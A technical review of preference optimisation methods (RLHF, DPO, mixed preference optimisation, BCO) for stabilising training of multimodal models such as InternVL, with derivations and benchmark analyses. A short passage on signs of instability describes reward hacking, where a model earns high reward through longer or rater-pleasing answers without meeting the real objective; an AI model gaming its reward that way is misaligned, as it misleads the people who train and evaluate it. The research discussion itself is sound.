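# Preference optimisation for stabilising the training of multimodal instruction-tuned models

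## How multimodal models are trained on preferences, and what makes training unstable

Preference optimisation trains a language model on pairs of answers, one better and one worse, instead of on single answers to copy. It usually comes last, after the model has learned to predict text and then to follow instructions. Developers of vision-language models, which generate text about images, adopted it from text-only chatbots. They used it at first mainly to reduce hallucination (statements about an image that it does not support) and later to improve reasoning as well. The two standard methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). RLHF trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the main model to produce answers that score highly. DPO trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a scoring model.

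Both methods can damage a model as well as improve it. After preference training, a model may repeat itself until it reaches its output limit, describe objects that are not in the picture, or lose skills it had. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025), the technical report on a family of open models from Shanghai AI Laboratory, still described stable and scalable reinforcement learning for multimodal models as an open problem.

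### The parts of a vision-language model

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) divides a typical model into an encoder, a language model and a connector between them. The encoder turns an image into numerical features. Developers rarely train the encoder or the language model from scratch, since good ones already exist and the connector takes little compute to train.

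LLaVA, the open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), uses the simplest form of this layout. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a network already trained to match images with captions, and produces a grid of feature vectors. A single trainable matrix converts each vector to the size of a word embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a token (a word or part of one). These visual tokens enter the input sequence alongside the text, and the language model writes its answer one token at a time.

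Newer systems keep this arrangement. In Qwen2.5-VL, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), image patches enter the language model's context like the embedding of any other token. InternVL3.5 represents each patch of an image as 1,024 visual tokens, then compresses them to 256 before the language model processes them. Some other designs use a connector that extracts a small set of vectors from the image, or insert extra layers inside the language model where text and image features mix.

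The parts differ greatly in size. In Qwen-VL, an earlier model that Yin and colleagues use as their example, the connector has about 0.08 billion parameters, under 1% of the total, while the encoder has 1.9 billion and the language model 7.7 billion. The imbalance is greater in the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, which has 0.3 billion parameters for vision and 8.2 billion for language. The language model has also learned a great deal about which words tend to go together, so it can produce a plausible sentence about a kitchen whether or not the picture supports it. Preference training often updates only the language model. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) froze the encoder and the connector, whereas *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) left every parameter trainable.

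### Instruction tuning and its limits

A language model joined to an encoder still needs training before it can act as an assistant. Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first used 595,000 image-caption pairs to train only the matrix connecting the encoder to the language model, so that image features came to resemble word embeddings the language model could use. They then trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 pieces of reasoning. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object coordinates, without access to the images. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account of the field, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to this tuning and little to the architecture.

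The second stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate given answers token by token. Write x for the image and the instruction together, yₜ for the t-th token of the answer, and π for the probability that the model assigns. The loss for one example is

L(SFT) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The loss is summed over only the answer tokens, with the image and question as context. InternVL3.5 uses the same loss but weights each token by 1/√N, where N is the number of answer tokens, so that neither long nor short answers dominate.

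During SFT the model predicts each token from the preceding tokens of a given answer. In use it continues from its own output, so an early mistake becomes part of the text from which it predicts later tokens. InternVL2-8B scored 58.3 on MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, when it answered directly, but 56.8 when it used a chain of thought (written reasoning before the final answer). Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to the mismatch between training and use. Errors have more room to accumulate in a long rationale than in a short answer.

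The explanation is plausible, but the same paper's results are also consistent with another. After SFT on reasoned answers, chain of thought overtook direct answering on MathVista (64.2 against 62.7), even though the loss was still pure imitation. A shortage of long, reasoned answers in the original training data may therefore account for part of the decline. On POPE, a hallucination test, chain of thought still trailed direct answering (84.0 against 86.5).

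Another limit of SFT is that it uses only good examples, so its loss lowers the probability of any particular bad answer only indirectly, because all probabilities must sum to one. Wang, Gao and colleagues regard the use of negative examples, which makes poor outputs less likely, as the core advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation.

### Preference pairs and reinforcement learning from human feedback

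A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. For a vision-language model, the prompt includes an image. In one pair from the dataset of Wang, Chen and colleagues, the chosen answer lists a pizza's toppings as tomatoes, artichokes, cheese and a green sauce, while the rejected answer opens in the same way but adds peppers, olives and onion. The labels can come from human raters, another model or a rule that checks the final answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The answers may be on-policy, meaning the model in training produced them, or off-policy, meaning they came from elsewhere.

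To turn verdicts into a trainable quantity, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every answer has a hidden reward r and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on the gap between two rewards:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The probability that y⁺ is preferred is 50% when the rewards are equal and about 73% when its reward is higher by 1. Adding ten to both rewards leaves this probability unchanged, which has large consequences for DPO.

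In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to the pairs. They typically start from the SFT model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and minimise −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which pushes the scores of chosen and rejected answers apart. They then train the main model, which the literature calls the policy, to maximise

E(r(x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model generates. The reference model π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the current model's own answers, so it grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The constant β sets how strongly the objective penalises that drift. Rafailov and colleagues give several reasons for the penalty: the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was trained on, and without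 the penalty the model's answers may become less varied or collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

Because text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate this objective directly, so they usually use proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each cycle, the policy samples new answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) from the score. A value model estimates how much reward to expect at each point in the answer. The update then raises the probability of individual tokens that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. A clipping rule limits each update by removing any gain from raising the ratio of new to old probability above 1 + ε for a good answer, or lowering it below 1 − ε for a bad one.

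Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that this procedure keeps four models in memory at once and needs a lot of tuning. The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained against it for long enough can find poor answers that score well. The policy also generates its own training data, so its starting quality affects training. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that online training, which samples new answers as it goes, was more stable for stronger models than for weaker ones.

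### From the RLHF objective to DPO

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the same objective leads to a loss with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. The derivation is short. For a fixed prompt x, both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β. Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model in favour of answers with high reward:

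π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

The sum in Z(x) runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting π* into the quantity to be minimised gives

KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x).

Since Z(x) does not depend on π, we only need to minimise the KL term. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so the optimal policy is π*.

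As a recipe this is useless, because nobody can sum over every possible text to compute Z(x). Taking logarithms and rearranging, however, expresses the reward through the optimal policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable term cancels. Replacing π* with the policy in training, and maximising the probability of the verdicts in the dataset, yields the DPO loss for one pair:

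L(DPO) = −log σ( β log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ).

The implicit reward of an answer is β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), the log of how much likelier the answer is under the policy than under the reference model, multiplied by a constant β. The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The policy starts out equal to the reference model, so the margin starts at zero and the loss at log 2, or 0.693. The loss falls as the margin grows but never reaches zero, so the gradient always favours a wider margin.

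Each update follows the gradient of log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x), weighted by β σ(−margin), so pairs that the model still ranks wrongly affect the update more than pairs it already ranks well. In experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, a naive version without this weight could make the language model degenerate.

DPO needs only two models and a fixed set of answers, which makes it an offline method. But according to Xiao and colleagues, it generalises less well to unfamiliar prompts, is more sensitive to wrong labels, and applies one judgement to a whole answer, so one wrong step in a long chain of reasoning counts against all of it.

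### Likelihood displacement

The cancellation that makes DPO practical also removes information about absolute level from the loss. Suppose β is 0.1, and compare two outcomes of training on the same pair, where an answer's log-ratio is log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), with natural logarithms.

| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Probability of the chosen answer relative to before | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
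| +5 | −5 | about 148 times as likely | 1.0 | 0.313 |
| −20 | −30 | about two billionths as likely | 1.0 | 0.313 |

Both outcomes have the same loss and give the next update the same weight. But in the second, the model assigns almost no probability to the answer that raters preferred. The lost probability moves to answers outside the pair, which no rater has judged.

A log-ratio of −20 can reflect only a small change per token, because the log-ratio is a sum over all the tokens in an answer. In the dataset of Wang, Chen and colleagues, chosen answers with checkable results average 300 tokens. Spread evenly over that length, a log-ratio of −20 makes each token only about 6% less likely. Whether the fall does harm depends on which tokens account for most of it and on what text becomes more likely instead.

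In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen answers while their margin over rejected answers still grows. They regard it as benign when the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and as catastrophic when they are much worse. Both kinds appeared in simple experiments with text-only models, a single prompt and one-token answers. When the team trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants such as a lower-case "yes" took its place. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic test, preference training meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to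 33.4%.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, showed that the KL penalty in DPO's original objective cannot be relied on to keep chosen answers likely. They proved that the DPO loss can also be derived from a weaker objective, which penalises drift only on the answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt out of an astronomical number. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high, every optimum of this weaker objective leaves each answer in the dataset, including the chosen ones, with at most 37% of its former probability. The theorem does not establish that a given training run will reach such an optimum.

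Multimodal training shows the same tendency. *mDPO* (2024) reports that the likelihood of chosen answers often decreases during DPO and attributes this to an objective that rewards only relative preference. Wang, Chen and colleagues also saw the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers fall together. Huang and colleagues' curves for InternVL3-14B are less clear-cut. Under DPO, the implicit reward of chosen answers rose, turned down after about 1,000 steps and ended near +2, while that of rejected answers fell to −25. A reward of +2 means that chosen answers were still more likely than under the reference model, so no displacement had occurred on balance by Razin and colleagues' test, which compares the end of training with the start. The curves show a late reversal, which is weaker evidence of collapse than the paper suggests.

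### Signs of instability and rival diagnoses

Developers can spot one warning sign, a falling probability of chosen answers, in the training logs without generating any text. To spot the others, they have to examine the model's outputs.

The most visible failure is output that repeats itself or contains no usable answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that after they trained InternVL2-8B with DPO, 16.4% of its responses were gibberish or repetition with no extractable answer. In one case the model reached its conclusion, then kept numbering empty steps until it hit the length limit. Adding an imitation loss to DPO cut the share to 0.4%. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem, because DPO raised the model's chain-of-thought score on M3CoT, a reasoning test, from 57.0 to 72.7.

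Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without meeting the actual objective, is harder to spot because the training curves look normal. Typical shortcuts are writing longer answers or using a style that raters like. Xiao and colleagues stress that DPO, like RLHF, is vulnerable to reward hacking, even though its reward is only implicit.

Another sign of instability is that results depend heavily on settings that ought to matter little. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ raised the M3CoT score by 19.6 points over the starting model, while a rate ten times lower brought moderate gains and a rate ten times higher caused a drastic drop. They ran this comparison with their own method, which they had designed to prevent collapse. The choice of β also matters, because in the formula halving it doubles the gap in log-ratios that a given margin requires, and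 so lets the model move much further from where it began.

Finally, a model may lose abilities it had before, which researchers call the alignment tax. Huang and colleagues found that DPO lowered InternVL3-14B's score on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, from 88.48 to 86.89 and the 8B version's from 88.80 to 86.85, although much of the training data targeted hallucination. Mathematics and reasoning seem especially vulnerable. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four earlier studies in which DPO tended to weaken them, and points out that when a problem has few correct answers, displaced probability is likely to move to wrong ones.

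Researchers agree on these symptoms much more than on their cause. Wang, Chen and colleagues think that comparing two answers teaches a model too little on its own, so they add losses for the quality of single answers and for imitation, a mixture they call mixed preference optimisation (MPO). Huang and colleagues blame the unlimited push against rejected answers, which also lowers the probability of the chosen answers because the two share many correct tokens. *mDPO* raises the concern that a model can learn a preference from the text alone, as if the image were absent. Razin and colleagues trace displacement to the data. They find that it is worst where the two answers are most alike in the model's internal representation, and that it occurs even without the factors that earlier work had blamed, such as long answers or an initial SFT phase. Wang, Gao and colleagues blame offline training,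 which generally has a lower ceiling than online training, and use it to prepare a model for an online stage. These explanations are compatible. For instance, an unlimited push against rejected answers would do more harm when the paired answers share a lot of text. But they point to different remedies, namely a new loss, new data or fresh sampling, and a developer has to know which of them produces the improvement.

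### Benchmarks that recur

The experiments on these remedies rely on a small set of tests. Five concern hallucination and three concern reasoning.

- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is in an image.
- Object HalBench measures how often image descriptions mention objects that are not there, per response and per mention; lower is better.
- MMHal-Bench grades free-form answers to questions about images and reports an overall score and a hallucination rate.
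- AMBER checks several kinds of hallucination without using a language model as judge.
- HallusionBench probes errors that arise from visual illusions or from trusting language habits over the picture.
- M3CoT contains questions from several disciplines that require multi-step reasoning with images.
- MathVista tests mathematical reasoning over charts, diagrams and other pictures.
- MMMU poses expert-level questions with images from many academic subjects.

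## Mixed preference optimisation: adding a quality loss and an imitation loss to DPO

After DPO, 16.4% of InternVL2-8B's responses were unusable. Wang, Chen and colleagues reduced this to 0.4% by adding an imitation loss, and to 0.3% with the full MPO loss. The drop is the most direct evidence for the view that DPO fails because its loss is purely relative.

The broken responses are much as that view predicts. Asked to compare the temperatures of two gas samples, the DPO-trained model alternated between sentences about kinetic energy and particle mass until it hit the length limit. Asked why people cannot yet go to Mars, it repeatedly copied the passage in the question. Both responses contained the relevant facts but never gave an answer. Wang, Chen and colleagues do not name the test set behind their counts, though the examples come from M3CoT. If the counts do too, the DPO model was right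 on about 87% of the questions it finished (72.7 out of 83.6), against 79% for MPO. The DPO model may have finished mainly the easier questions, but the figures still suggest that DPO taught it a good deal about reasoning and damaged its ability to write out answers.

One reservation is that the team tuned the learning rate only for MPO, so a gentler DPO run might have broken fewer responses.

### The three losses

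MPO keeps the DPO loss and adds two others. Write r⁺ and r⁻ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, and N for the number of tokens in the chosen answer. The loss for one pair is

L(MPO) = 0.8 × L(preference) + 0.2 × L(quality) + 1 × L(generation), where

L(preference) = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻)

L(quality) = −log σ(r⁺ − δ) − log σ(δ − r⁻)

L(generation) = −log π(y⁺|x) / N.

The preference loss is the standard DPO loss. The quality loss compares each answer's reward with a threshold δ, and falls as the chosen answer's reward rises above δ and the rejected answer's reward drops below it. The generation loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens.

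Wang, Chen and colleagues set β to 0.1 and trained for one epoch in batches of 256. The learning rate rose to 5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 5% of steps, then decayed to zero. After comparing ten existing algorithms, they chose DPO and, for the quality loss, binary classifier optimisation (BCO). They then tuned the loss weights on M3CoT, keeping the sum of the first two at 1.

An unrelated method for text-only models has the same name and abbreviation. A reward model first sorts the preference pairs by the gap between the two responses' scores. The model is then trained with DPO on the pairs with large gaps, and afterwards with RLHF on those with small gaps, using the DPO-trained model as the reference. The InternVL method instead adds up three losses at every step.

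### The quality loss and its moving threshold

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced BCO in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* to remove the need for preference pairs. Chatbot users often rate a single answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and these ratings are much easier to collect than comparisons. BCO treats the implicit reward as the output of a classifier that should label good answers 1 and bad answers 0.

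Jung and colleagues justified this by proving that the classifier's loss is always larger than the DPO loss, so that pushing it down also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. The proof takes one line of algebra. With the threshold at zero, the classifier's loss on a pair is the logarithm of the left-hand side of

(1 + e^(−r⁺))(1 + e^(r⁻)) = 1 + e^(−(r⁺ − r⁻)) + e^(−r⁺) + e^(r⁻).

The DPO loss is the logarithm of the first two terms on the right. The other two terms are positive and account for the whole difference between the losses. Subtracting a threshold δ from both rewards doesn't change the DPO loss, but it changes the two extra terms to e^(−(r⁺ − δ)) and e^(r⁻ − δ). Their sum is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards.

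This choice of threshold is a drawback if the loss is meant to fix an absolute reward level. Suppose two outcomes have the same margin of 1, one with rewards of +0.5 and −0.5 and the other with rewards of −2 and −3. The DPO loss is 0.313 for both. A classifier with its threshold fixed at zero has a loss of 0.948 for the first and 2.176 for the second. If δ is instead the midpoint of each pair, the classifier's loss reduces to −2 log σ(margin / 2), which depends only on the margin and is 0.948 for both.

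In practice, Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average reward of good answers and the average reward of bad ones, tracked with a moving average, rather than setting it separately for each pair. Wang, Chen and colleagues likewise describe δ as a moving average of previous rewards. The quality loss therefore compares rewards across prompts, which DPO does not. If both answers in a pair fall far below the dataset average, the quality loss pushes the chosen answer up strongly, while the DPO loss does not change.

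In Jung and colleagues' text-only experiments, the classifier loss without the shift gave worse results than DPO on two preference datasets. Adding the shift improved the results markedly, and they overtook DPO's in two of the combinations of model and dataset. These experiments measured how often GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the model's answers, so they do not establish whether the shift makes a collapse in probability more or less likely.

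### A worked example

If the chosen answers in a dataset have a reward of 2.5 and the rejected ones −2.5, δ settles at 0 and the margin is 5. If every reward then falls by 3, with β at 0.1, each answer's log-probability falls by 30, which makes each chosen answer about ten trillion times less likely. For an answer of 200 tokens, each token becomes about 14% less likely on average. The generation loss before the fall is denoted g.

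| Moment | r⁺ | r⁻ | δ | Preference loss | Quality loss | Generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.158 | g |
| Just after it | −0.5 | −5.5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.978 | g + 0.15 |
| Once δ has caught up | −0.5 | −5.5 | −3 | 0.007 | 0.158 | g + 0.15 |

The preference loss does not change during the fall. The quality loss jumps, then returns to its old value as the moving average follows the rewards down. Only the generation loss stays higher until the chosen answers recover. The quality loss therefore resists a rapid fall, and does so for longer if the average moves slowly, but it sets no lower limit on the rewards. Wang, Chen and colleagues' description of it as teaching the absolute quality of each answer is accurate only relative to a standard that drifts with the model.

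The balance between the terms also changes during training. The next table shows how strongly each weighted term pushes up the log-probability of a 200-token chosen answer, with δ at the midpoint. Each value is the negative derivative of the weighted loss with respect to that log-probability.

| Margin | Preference | Quality | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.0095 | 0.0054 | 0.0050 |
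| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.0050 |

At the start of training, the preference term is eight times as strong as the generation term. By a margin of 5, the preference term has almost vanished and the generation term is about nine times as strong as it. The two comparative terms also push the rejected answer down as hard as they push the chosen one up, so these pushes largely cancel where the answers share most of their words. The generation term has no opposing push, so it is a better safeguard than its initial size would suggest.

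However, the generation loss has less influence on longer answers, because it is divided by the number of tokens and the preference and quality losses are not. For a 2,000-token answer, its weight on each token is only 0.0005. MMPR, the preference dataset the team built for MPO, contains chosen answers of about that length, though the average is much shorter. The protection is therefore weakest for the longest chains of thought, where a model has the most opportunities to make mistakes.

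### Earlier mixtures in text-only training

Researchers had already combined DPO with an imitation loss in text-only models. Wang, Chen and colleagues relate their model's repetitive outputs to the analysis in *Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024), which proposed DPO-Positive to fix failures of preference optimisation. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) groups DPO-Positive with other methods that use SFT-style regularisation in preference training.

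MPO's closest predecessor is the method in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). The team started from Llama-2-70B-chat and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with about 7,500 training examples. The model wrote 30 solutions to each problem, and the team drew ten pairs from these, each pairing a solution that reached the right answer with one that didn't. They then trained the model on the DPO loss plus the same length-averaged imitation loss that MPO uses, giving the imitation loss a weight of 1 and setting DPO's β to 0.1. The updated model wrote new solutions for the next round.

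One round of training with the DPO and imitation losses combined raised accuracy from 55.6% to 73.1%. DPO alone reached 61.8% on the same pairs, and imitation of the right solutions alone reached 65.2%. Imitation followed by DPO reached only 60.3%, less than either alone. These results suggest that the imitation loss has to be applied during DPO, because a model that has already learned to imitate can lose the benefit. Three more rounds raised accuracy to 81.6%, but the last added only half a point.

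Pang and colleagues also tracked the model's probabilities for right and wrong solutions during training on GSM8K. DPO alone made right solutions less likely, while DPO with the imitation loss made them more likely. The imitation loss alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of right ones.

Results were less clear on MATH, a dataset of harder competition problems. Accuracy was 12.5% before training, 12.4% after DPO and 17.7% after one round with the mixture. Imitation alone reached 16.8%, so the comparison between answers added little. Under DPO, the probability of the right solutions barely rose. DPO can therefore fail to improve reasoning even when the chosen answers do not become less likely, although adding the imitation loss helps whether or not their probability falls.

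Raising β does not give the same protection. Liu, Lu and colleagues explain that β scales DPO's gradient without changing its direction, so each update still raises the chosen answer's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's with equal weight. An imitation loss changes the direction by adding a term that raises the chosen answer's log-probability, with no matching term for the rejected one.

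Their smallest example has three possible answers, a, b and c, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one preference, for a over b. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever b has zero probability, regardless of how the rest is split between a and c. A policy that gives a and c a probability of 0.5 each is therefore optimal, even though it makes c, the worst answer, five times as likely as under the reference model. Adding −log π(a) to the loss makes always answering a the only optimal policy.

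Liu, Lu and colleagues also derived the mixed loss from a principle of caution. Because a fitted reward model may overrate answers unlike those in the dataset, the team looked for the policy that does best against the least favourable reward model among those that fit the data reasonably well:

max over π, min over r, of η E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β KL(π ‖ π₀)] + L(r).

Here y comes from the policy and y′ from a baseline set of answers, L(r) is the ordinary loss for fitting a reward model to the pairs, and η sets the degree of caution. Under certain conditions on the set of reward models, the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed reward model, the best policy is then the reweighted reference model from the derivation of DPO, and the terms r(x, y) − β KL together average β log Z(x). The reward of a baseline answer is β log(π(y′|x) / π₀(y′|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting it cancels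 β log Z(x), and since π₀ is fixed, what remains to be minimised is

−ηβ E[log π(y′|x)] + L(DPO).

If the baseline answers are the chosen ones, the first term is an imitation loss. Liu, Lu and colleagues proved that, with n preference pairs, the cautious rule yields a policy whose shortfall against any other policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as long as the data cover the other policy's answers well.

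The theorem supports the form of the loss more than it supports MPO's settings. In the proof, η and β both shrink roughly as 1/√n, so the weight on imitation, ηβ, shrinks roughly as 1/n. MPO uses a constant weight of 1 and averages over tokens. The derivation does neither, so the case for these choices is empirical.

By 2026 the simpler mixture had become a standard recipe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as a setting in TRL, a software library for this kind of training, with equal weights on DPO and imitation. The guide explains the pairing much as Wang, Chen and colleagues do: DPO can teach a model to rank correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning without teaching it to produce correct reasoning.

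### Results on InternVL2

MPO raised InternVL2-8B's score on MathVista from 58.3 to 67.0 and on M3CoT from 59.3 to 79.2. In late 2024, the MathVista result put the 8-billion-parameter model nearly level with InternVL2-76B, which scored 67.5. Both gains compare direct answers before training with chain-of-thought answers after it. Wang, Chen and colleagues also report scores that allow a like-for-like comparison, including some on MMVet, a general test of questions about images.

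| Test | Direct, before | Direct, after | Chain of thought, before | Chain of thought, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT | 59.3 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 79.2 |
| MathVista | 58.3 | 64.5 | 56.8 | 67.0 |
| MMVet | 54.2 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
| POPE | 86.9 | 87.0 | 82.9 | 88.1 |

When the model uses a chain of thought both before and after MPO, it gains 10.2 points on MathVista and 22.2 on M3CoT, which is more than the headline gains. Before MPO, a chain of thought lowered the score on three of the four tests, but afterwards it raised the score on all four. The change on POPE matters most for the argument about stability, because a chain of thought had previously lowered the score there by four points.

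The M3CoT gain probably overstates the general benefit, because MMPR includes questions from M3CoT and the model was therefore trained on the same type of problem. The team also tuned the loss weights on M3CoT, and the starting model has identical scores in the tuning experiments and the main results, which suggests that both used the same test questions. The six other reasoning tests, including MathVista, are a better guide to how far the benefit carries over. The 8B model gained an average of 6.0 points on them, with gains ranging from 2.8 on MMMU to 8.7 on MathVista.

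Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that the 76B model improved more than the 8B model and take this as a sign that the method scales. The difference is slight, with an average gain over all seven reasoning tests of 8.2 points for the larger model and 8.0 for the smaller. The larger model gained far more than the smaller one on a version of MathVerse that puts the whole problem in the image (14.0 points against 4.6), but far less on MathVista (3.4 against 8.7).

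MMPR contains no text-only examples, so text-only tests are a way to check for an alignment tax. The average over 13 tests rose from 62.1 to 63.0. Most of that rise came from two tests: TheoremQA, a set of university-level science problems, went from 15.6 to 20.8, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions, went from 52.3 to 56.4. The IFEval gain can be explained by the team's decision to put responses without a clear final answer among the rejected ones. Six of the other scores fell. The largest drop was on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 73.2 to 71.0. MPO avoided a general loss of language ability, but the model may have lost some knowledge.

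### Gains by size in later InternVL models

The developers later applied MPO across their model family. InternVL's training guide, *Mixed Preference Optimization*, lists versions of InternVL2.5 with and without MPO at seven sizes, from 1B to 78B. It gives the size of MMPR as about 3 million pairs, of which training used only around 400,000. The guide also warns that outsiders may get lower scores on general questions about images because, for privacy reasons, the developers did not release training instructions that came from users of their public demo.

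*InternVL3* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores before and after MPO for every model size in the next generation. Each overall score averages seven tests of reasoning and mathematics.

| Model | Overall, before | Overall, after | Gain | MathVista, before | MathVista, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 25.1 | +0.5 | 47.2 | 45.8 |
| 2B | 30.7 | 32.4 | +1.7 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| 8B | 41.4 | 44.3 | +2.9 | 67.4 | 71.6 |
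| 9B | 41.6 | 43.1 | +1.5 | 68.8 | 71.5 |
| 14B | 46.2 | 49.9 | +3.7 | 70.5 | 75.1 |
| 38B | 48.3 | 52.8 | +4.5 | 71.2 | 75.1 |
| 78B | 50.5 | 54.6 | +4.1 | 74.0 | 79.0 |

The gain generally increases with model size, and the two smallest models got worse on MathVista. The 9B model breaks the pattern, but it is built on a different language model from the rest. The average gain peaks at 38B largely because of one test, DynaMath, where the score rose from 22.2 to 35.3. Without that test, the 38B model's average gain falls to 3.1 points, behind the 78B model's 4.3. MMMU scores hardly changed at any size, staying the same for three models, rising by 0.8 for two and falling for the other two.

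Larger models may simply learn more from comparing answers, or the source of the answers may have put the smallest models at a disadvantage. Zhu and colleagues generated the answers with the 8B, 38B and 78B models, then trained all seven sizes on the same set of about 300,000 samples. The 1B and 2B models therefore learned from models at least four times their size, whose answers included text the smaller models would rarely have produced. The 14B model also trained on other models' answers and still gained 3.7 points, so off-policy data alone cannot explain the pattern, but a wide gap in ability between the models that generated the answers and those trained on them might.

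Zhu and colleagues credit the algorithm for the improvement because the MPO data are a subset of the SFT data. This only partly rules out the data as the cause, since the answers that the three models generated, and the judgements of those answers, carry information about the models' own mistakes that ordinary SFT examples lack. The model trained with MPO also had an extra stage of training. The comparison is therefore evidence that the data, extra training and losses help in combination, but it does not show how much each loss contributes. The developers kept MPO as the offline stage of InternVL3.5.

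### Whether the imitation loss contradicts the diagnosis

Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute weak chains of thought to the mismatch between SFT and actual use, but MPO gives the most weight to a loss with the same form as SFT. They raise this objection themselves.

They reply that the two losses serve different purposes. SFT teaches a model to copy good answers. In MPO, the preference loss corrects the model's distribution by separating good answers from bad, and the generation loss is meant to stop the chosen answers from becoming less likely along with the rejected ones.

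The reply is incomplete. A gradient depends on the formula and the data, not on the loss's purpose. If imitating given text harms a model's reasoning, it should do so whichever of the two names the loss is given.

A stronger defence is that Wang, Chen and colleagues sampled MMPR's chosen answers from InternVL2 models, so InternVL2-8B was largely learning to continue the kind of text that it or a closely related model already wrote. This makes the mismatch that they attribute to SFT much smaller. The other two losses also counteract a side effect of imitation that Pang and colleagues observed, a rise in the probability of wrong answers.

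This defence holds only for answers close to the model's own. Pang and colleagues, who trained on text that the model had recently written, likewise consider it unclear whether the imitation loss is necessary when the answers come from elsewhere. If a developer uses answers from a stronger model, the generation loss is closer to ordinary SFT, and the objection largely applies again.

Imitation also makes it more important that the chosen answers are correct. Both teams labelled reasoning by its final answer, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer counts as chosen, and the generation loss then trains the model to reproduce every step. Pang and colleagues expected this to add considerable noise on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with four options, where a guess is right a quarter of the time. One round of training with the mixed loss still raised accuracy from 77.8%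 to 84.8%, compared with 82.8% for DPO.

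## Limiting the push against rejected answers

An imitation loss protects chosen answers by raising their probability. Huang and colleagues instead weaken DPO's push against rejected answers, because they believe it also lowers the probability of words that both answers share. Their method, ACPO (asymmetric constrained preference optimisation), gives the rejected answer less weight once the margin between the two answers is wide enough.

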